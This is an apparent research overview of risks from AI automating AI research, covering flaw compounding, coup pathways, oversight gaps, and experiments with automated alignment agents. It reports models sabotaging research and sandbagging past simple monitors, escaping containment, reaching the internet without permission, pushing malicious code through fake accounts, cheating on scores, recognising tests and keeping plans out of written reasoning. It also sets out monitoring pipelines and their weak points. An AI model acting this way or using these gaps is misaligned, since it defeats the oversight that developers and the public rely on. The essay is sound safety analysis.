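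These experiments made cheating very hard to avoid. Jose and Stastny gave the model hints about how to cheat and used coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. Real developers try to remove such faults, and the same model stayed much better aligned when Jose and Stastny trained it on tasks without them. But automated researchers could build training tasks faster than anyone can check them, and faulty tasks could end up being used in training.

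### Deliberate interference

A misaligned model that does AI research could do more damage than the same model used as a chatbot, because its work helps determine how the next model behaves. A model trying to pass its aims on to its successor might sabotage the experiments that would have revealed or corrected them. Safety experiments also fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure.

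Some evidence suggests that models can sabotage research and that training can make them inclined to. MacDiarmid's models sabotaged safety research, although training had rewarded them only for cheating on code. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues in which models deliberately did poor work on machine-learning experiments and simple monitors failed to detect it.

But these settings were artificial, so they don't show that a model would interfere during ordinary development. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic got past limits on their access, but doing so to finish a task is different from trying to shape a successor.

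One reply is that the lack of clear cases offers little reassurance, because a model that interfered would have reason to hide it. Chan and colleagues point out that hidden misbehaviour would also make it hard to tell whether safety was improving. The possibility of hidden interference is a fair reason to check research for sabotage, but it can't by itself support a high estimate of the risk, because the same argument would apply to a model that had never interfered with anything.

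### Would a small flaw grow?

Anthropic has warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood. A flaw would grow if each generation added more to it than the developer removed.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a flaw appears in a share f of a model's actions. Each new generation multiplies that share by k, and audits then remove a share c of the flaw. After n generations, its frequency is:

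f × (k × (1 − c))^n

The flaw grows only if k(1 − c) is greater than 1. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each generation, audits have to remove at least half of it to prevent growth:

| Share removed by audits (c) | Change per generation | Frequency after ten generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.2 times | About 0.6% |
| 0.5 | None | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 times | About 0.01% |

Audits that remove 60% of the flaw instead of 40% leave it more than fifty times rarer after ten generations.

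In most experiments so far, k has been below 1, so traits have faded even without audits. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express a love of owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists and repeated this for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after one generation and to 21.1% after ten.

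*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, through repeated training. When each generation of the model learned from documents written by the previous one, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs, and in those runs the model's writing generally got worse.

Traits did grow reliably in one setting, where Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Each round continued from the model produced by the previous round. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time. A developer that keeps updating the same model therefore has more reason to worry about traits compounding than one that restarts from the original.

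Real flaws may not follow the formula, because k and c can both change. Audits probably remove obvious flaws first, which leaves the ones that are harder to find. Audits can also miss a flaw completely. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers, and adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls. An audit without the system prompt would have missed the trait.

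The formula also leaves out new flaws. If each generation introduced another 0.1% that the audit missed, the frequency in the bottom row would settle near 0.5% instead of falling towards zero. Even an accurate frequency wouldn't measure the harm, since a flaw that appears once in ten thousand actions could do great harm if that action was a decision about how to train the next model.

### Dangerous abilities before defences

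Defences take time to build and install, and not all of that work speeds up with AI research. Suppose a developer has a model that can find serious software weaknesses, attackers get a similar model a year later, and the software's owners need nine months to fix the weaknesses. If AI progress became twice as fast but repairs took just as long, attackers would have their model after six months, three months before the repairs were finished.

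Chan and colleagues argue that the order in which AI gains abilities matters as much as the overall pace. For example, AI that predicts attacks could help people prevent them, but only if it comes before AI that makes the attacks much easier. They think safety research may lag because its success is harder to measure.

Institutions could fall behind as well. Anthropic points out that even a very intelligent AI can't hold an election sooner than the constitution allows. Workers need time to retrain, and governments in a hurry may pass rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

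Some critics doubt that AI progress is speeding up enough for this to matter. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he didn't "really see the cause for concern" and that things might or might not speed up. The article also noted that Anthropic issued its warning days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, which is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company. METR has since found, in October, that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which weakens the critics' doubts about speed.

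A better objection is that AI speeds up defenders too. People can use the same model to find weaknesses to fix or to exploit. Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress might push governments to act. Defences that are mostly software could therefore keep pace, especially if defenders get the best models first. But defences that depend on new laws, retrained workers or replaced equipment probably can't.

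### Control in fewer hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI that did these jobs could remove that obstacle.

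Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists three things that would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

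Automated AI research could contribute to all three. In a company with 1,000 researchers, any of them might notice a secret loyalty, object to it or tell a journalist. If 20 people and a large number of agents could do the same work, a leader who wanted to misuse the models would need far fewer people to agree or stay silent. Faster research could also give the company a longer lead over its rivals, and the company could keep its best models for internal use. Nief and colleagues suggest that someone could deliberately use subliminal learning to hide a trait in training data, though this would be unreliable because the effect is fragile.

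No experiment can test this argument as a whole. It assumes AI far more capable than today's in several fields, and a lead that rivals can't quickly close. If several companies and governments had similar systems, they could resist anyone who used one to try to seize power. But a model with a secret loyalty could be dangerous even without a lead, if many government offices and armed forces already used it.

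Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Sharing the most capable systems partly conflicts with giving defenders a head start, because each additional party with access could leak them. Giving access to a limited set of institutions, including some that could check the developer's power, would reduce both risks better than secrecy or open release.

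### Could successors be better aligned than their makers?

A flawed model can still help build a better one, just as a person with a bad habit can spot it in someone else and help them break it. Anthropic considers it possible that models will be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to solve alignment problems that people haven't. It also suggests that these models might be wise enough to stop if they couldn't solve them. Chan and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for hope. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, and agents leave detailed records that are easier to check than a person's unrecorded thinking. People who no longer write code or run experiments could also spend that time on oversight, unless the developer uses it to go faster.

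Automating research gradually would help too. If AI takes over one kind of task at a time, the developer can see how each change works out before handing over more, and can return to an earlier model when something goes wrong. The experiments in which traits faded suggest that small errors won't necessarily grow in the meantime.

This argument is strongest for errors that people can see, such as a training method that fails on new data. Extra time helps much less with a flaw that the developer's tests don't reveal. Developers may also have less time. A developer that builds a new generation every six months can study each one before starting the next, but one that builds a generation every two weeks would have to trust its automated tests or fall behind its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it may fail to build the tools needed to tell whether alignment is improving or getting worse.

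## Can people still oversee research done by AI?

People at the leading companies still set the direction of AI research, and they can stop it, as they did several times in 2026. But agents now produce far more work than anyone can read, so people depend on other AI systems to pick out what needs attention. Some of those systems missed serious incidents in 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, rather than because the company's oversight was good.

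### Understanding and control

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. This definition excludes a manager who approves every change without understanding any of them, and a researcher who understands what an agent is doing but can't stop it.

The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring software can still have a large gap, because checking costs money and delays releases.

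Automation can make AI research harder to oversee in several ways. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, and if progress speeds up, a single decision to train the next model could bring a much larger jump in ability. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Anthropic quoted one employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic chose these remarks, so they don't show how common the problem is. Some results may also be hard for anyone to follow, such as those that rely on new mathematics developed by an AI.

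But automation also makes some kinds of oversight easier. A developer can keep its agents' logs and record their internal activity. It can also constantly monitor everything they type, which few human employees would accept. AI can do much of this monitoring, perhaps more cheaply than people.

### How much can people check?

In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of model activity) for cases where Claude had reached the internet without permission. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

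People couldn't have reviewed these transcripts by hand. At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 4,000 people a full year. Reading only the flagged ones, at five minutes each, would still take a team of 100 nearly four years.

Random sampling is good at finding common errors but likely to miss rare ones. Anthropic eventually found four serious incidents. If each was confined to one transcript, someone who read 10,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of seeing any of them. Finding nothing in that sample would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 transcripts were bad, so the full set could still contain up to about 144,000 bad ones. People therefore need something to filter the records for them, and a model now does part of that filtering.

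Code review has the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

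This is a gain, because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But if eight times as much code brings eight times as many bugs of this kind, and the automated reviewer removes a third of them, 5.3 times as many as before still get through. The number of bugs per line would have to fall by about 80% to keep the total from rising. The test also used accidental bugs, and flaws that a model hid deliberately would presumably be harder to find.

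A company can also ask people to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A more useful measure would be how often users approved an action they should have refused.

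People may correct an AI less often because its work has improved, or because they have stopped looking for mistakes. Anthropic's staff now correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. By May, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged these sessions, and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The success rate might therefore have risen partly because users were checking less.

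Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier. Anthropic thinks failures have become less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

In 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models had not been told to target Hugging Face.

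The damage inside OpenAI is more relevant to automated research than the break-in at Hugging Face, which got more attention. If a model can tamper with the systems researchers use to run experiments, people can't fully trust the results, including results about the model itself. On 20 July, after discovering the compromise, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

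According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. It had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that.

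The new monitoring system works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute.
3. The investigators examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
4. If a critical security breach seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
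5. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the teams are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the models being monitored. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a problem, so a serious case could continue for an hour before anyone paused it. A hypothetical agent that acted every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour.

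The August measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering around a restricted training environment, and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI described its safeguards again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet. The company can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

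These changes should help a lot with breaches that software can detect, such as a connection to the internet, but much less with an agent that quietly designs a misleading experiment. Such an agent would break no network rule, so nobody would have a reason to order it to stop.

### Where the compute went

OpenAI's experience with Astra also showed how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI found that most of the compute Astra lost in the following week went to other models, whose reinforcement-learning compute rose by 17.2%.

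Together with the 59% fall for Astra, this implies that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI similarly writes that compute will naturally be put to other uses when new controls are introduced.

Moving work to less capable models is safer if Astra is the main danger, so the substitution isn't necessarily a failure. OpenAI also says it prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the new environments. But a pause meant to give people time to catch up with the agents works poorly if the agents continue at nearly the same rate with another model. One week of data from one company can't show how much progress the substitution preserved, since an hour of compute may yield less progress on an older model.

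### What Anthropic noticed, and when

Anthropic's serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests, not in research on a successor model. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Claude, which had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, gained unauthorized access to real systems.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan relied on an agent to find relevant records, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missing records in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

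The first stage of the wider search scanned for web addresses, so the result is fairly reassuring about unauthorized internet access but less so about sabotage of research code, which might not involve a web address.

Anthropic also responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the end of August the company had extended offline monitoring to most internal use of agents. This monitoring uses software to check records afterwards, so it can reveal a harmful action but can't block it.

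Access to records is not enough for oversight. METR saw extensive private data when it studied research at Anthropic in the autumn, but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about the evidence.

### The case in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the company's most detailed argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers models up to mid-July, including an internal one called Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

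Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do something harmful without being detected. In tests, they did badly at reasoning in ways that people couldn't follow, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. Anthropic then argues that misalignment severe enough to matter would probably have been visible during training or testing, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of any that remained.

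A model trying to sabotage research would probably have to think about it many times, and monitoring needs to catch only one of those thoughts. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each thought, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of 100 such thoughts is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

But this calculation assumes that monitoring has an independent chance of catching the model at each thought. If the model can keep its plans out of its written reasoning, or can tell when nobody is monitoring it, the 5% could fall to nearly zero every time, and a hundred chances would be little better than one. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false, and it lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes as a limitation of its argument.

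Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice a problem. His main example is that the company discovered the internet access in the set of 141,000 tests only through a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI. He also notes that Anthropic disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions.

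He also raises a concern about training. Anthropic disclosed that its scoring of models had often included their chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to drop the plan or only to stop writing it down. In the second case, monitoring would become less useful even though its results looked better, because it would miss the unwritten plans.

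Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing all this, and the report moderately improved his view of the company. His judgement is fair, because a company that published less would look safer to outsiders. The number of failures companies disclose is therefore a poor way to compare their oversight.

### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

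They had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report and did no separate investigation inside the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The review is therefore an informed reading of Anthropic's own evidence, and it would take a deeper investigation to establish how well the monitoring works in practice.

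### Models that suspect a test

Most evidence about a model's behaviour comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic acknowledges in the Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its assessments of their alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the problem could undermine those assessments quite a bit, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned.

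A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but if it behaves better, tests can understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of evaluations and 20% of its real work, it will misbehave in 0.25% of evaluations and 4% of its real work, which is sixteen times the rate in testing.

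Testers could look only at the cases where the model expressed no suspicion, but in this example that would leave only 50 of every 1,000 tests. If the model behaved well in all 50, the testers could say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in no more than about 6% of such cases. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down.

It can be hard to tell why newer AI models behave better in a test. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test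 explains the improvement.

Both could have contributed. In that scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, but this doesn't settle why the newer models improved. To find out, testers would need scenarios that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work, which get harder to build as the models get better at noticing small inconsistencies.

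### When the model also builds the tests

Test awareness becomes a bigger problem if the model being tested, or a closely related one, helped to write the test. The scenarios a model writes may have a recognisable style, and its successor, perhaps trained partly on similar text, could learn to associate that style with tests. The developer might then see less misbehaviour in the successor's tests only because the successor is better at recognising them.

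A model that builds tests may also fail to test for its own weaknesses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those flaws will get past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may miss the same flaws, and 10% will still get through. Using a model from another developer should help, though models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same flaws.

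METR's doubts about monitoring matter more as research becomes automated. Today, a person who distrusts a test result can often look at how a colleague built the test. If agents wrote the test, ran it and summarised the result, that person has to trust the monitoring of all three steps. If a misaligned model could make the tests slightly easier to pass, it wouldn't have to hide its behaviour from every one of them.

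AI reviewers can still be useful critics of their own developer's work. Anthropic had Claude review the Risk Report before publication. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic might be training its models towards the same things it measures, a serious criticism that Anthropic published. But criticising an argument people have written out is easier than finding a flaw another model has tried to hide.

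Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how often AI systems try to subvert oversight and keep lists of what each system has permission to do. The permission lists would be easier to produce. They could show, for instance, that the same agent is allowed to edit both a training script and the test used to evaluate the result, and the company could fix this before anything went wrong. Counts of subversion attempts would be harder to interpret, because a company that improved its monitoring might report more incidents even as its models behaved better.

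### Is oversight what keeps the risk low?

There is a reasonable case that oversight is still working. The companies found the incidents, told the public and stopped valuable training while they fixed the problems. OpenAI strengthened its security at what it calls "great cost". Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which it couldn't have done for human work because nobody keeps such complete records of what people do. Published incidents also give a one-sided picture, because attempts that a safeguard blocks immediately rarely become news.

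This case is weaker because Anthropic learned of one incident about seven months late, and OpenAI's monitoring hadn't covered all the runs that needed it. A failed stopping mechanism is especially worrying because people need it most when other safeguards have already failed. Good repairs after an incident are valuable, but they prevent a catastrophe only if the early incidents are small enough to survive.

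The incidents may have been small more because the models were limited than because the safeguards worked. Anthropic divides the risk into three factors, which multiply to give the expected harm: how likely misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and what share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. If the models can't yet do much harm, the expected harm is small even when the other two factors are uncertain. If a new model could do ten times as much harm, the safeguards would have to let through a tenth of the share they do now to keep the risk the same, unless misalignment also became less likely.

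METR's explanation seems better supported by current evidence, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also means that a low rating for one model is weak evidence about the next. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On Anthropic's general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. One model can therefore be much better than another at research, the work that most needs oversight, with almost the same general score.

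*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI describes that as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody has seen before.

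## Can automated researchers make AI safer?

A safety case for every new model would take a lot of research, and developers hope that AI will do much of it. The argument for automating safety research has four premises:

1. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has too few researchers.
2. AI can do the missing work.
3. People can check the results.
4. Safety research will get enough of the new labour to keep up with AI's growing abilities.

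Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 are good evidence that AI can do alignment research when a computer can score the results. It is much less clear that people can check the rest of the work, or that safety research will keep pace.

### A shortage of researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas for alignment research than people to pursue them. They would like to give AI the well-defined problems so that researchers have more time for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement.

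The shortage could get worse. If AI speeds up capability research (work that makes models more able) while safety research still depends on people, safety researchers may run out of time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares this worry, and in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* he proposes aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and probably much easier, and that such an AI could then help with the remaining work.

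### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents far outscored two human researchers, was about weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model provides the training signal for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI that is smarter than its supervisors. If the strong model only copies the weak one, it will copy its mistakes too, so researchers want the strong model to use what it already knows to do better.

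Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's answers recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher.

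Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which chose their own ideas and shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison with people is rough. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have had 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. This meant the test data helped guide their search, so the 0.97 may be too high.

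Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, not 0.97.

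The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's mistakes. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The method depended on a feature of the small models and their dataset that was missing in the new setting. Wen and colleagues tried only one idea and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so other methods might still work on large models. But the 97% measures progress on a small test problem, not how close Anthropic is to supervising an AI smarter than its staff.

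People chose the problem, the scoring measure, the models and the data, and removed patterns that would have given away the answers. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, but they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One agent working on math problems found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Agents also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answers. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found.

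Anthropic concludes that evaluation could replace coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If so, the field would mainly be short of people who can design good tests, and thousands of agents that are good at raising scores wouldn't fix that shortage.

### Ten measurable failures

Anthropic's researchers next tried a wider range of problems. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported on agents that worked on ten failures, one at a time.

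For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents weren't allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to count. The best methods achieved these results:

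| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group | 60% |
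| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures match the range of 26% to 96% in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But they come from the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, and each is the best of 44 to 221 attempts, so luck probably raised them somewhat.

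The gains carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen. On a separate benchmark for each failure, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model all ten times. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and another judges the result.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

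The training also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues had planned to reject any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could fail to detect a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the study described the methods as "preserving general capability", and the revised version added the word "largely". The revision also has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

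Another check, which rejected models that refused too many harmless requests, worked better. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring version got 48 points but failed the researchers' check. The best version that passed got 22. Without the check, the agents would have produced a less helpful model that looked much safer.

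Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures that these people chose, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents' best methods, averaged across runs, and 20% for the average human proposal. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

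The people also couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents made dozens of attempts, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. It shows that they can try many methods cheaply, since running the model cost about $4 an hour and the people earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so people may contribute more by building the tests than by suggesting methods.

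The part of the study closest to building a successor used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is promising because developers may want to use an older model they understand well to align a newer one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. The result therefore doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

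Cheating was rarer than it had been in other tests of AI research. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly where an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. They found these cases partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, which will work only as long as agents write down what they are doing.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

All of these experiments had a score, but many important questions in alignment don't. For example, no benchmark can establish whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it had the chance to take control of its own training. Researchers have to weigh indirect evidence and can easily misjudge it.

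*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because the AI doing the research may itself be misaligned and sabotage it, so a developer can't simply trust its work. It could also fail because nobody finds a solution, but then the developer at least knows not to proceed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which the AI doesn't sabotage the research, but its convincing results contain serious errors that nobody notices. The developer then wrongly believes that the next model is safe.

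Human research contains such errors too, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives several reasons to expect more of them from AI. If training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that look unlike human ones, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Because agents share weights and training data, many may make the same mistake.

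Shared mistakes can make people far too confident in a safety assessment. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 1 in 20.

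Capability research has a similar problem, but its errors are easier to find and correct. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that a company can eventually judge its capability research by its revenue, and can try again if something fails. Alignment research depends more on fallible human judgement, and people might not recover from the worst failures. Carlsmith summarises a related objection from another critic, that developers train models by penalising bad results but can't do this with an AI takeover, the result they most need to prevent. Automation may therefore help capability research more than alignment research, even at a company that would prefer the opposite.

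### Starting with what people can check

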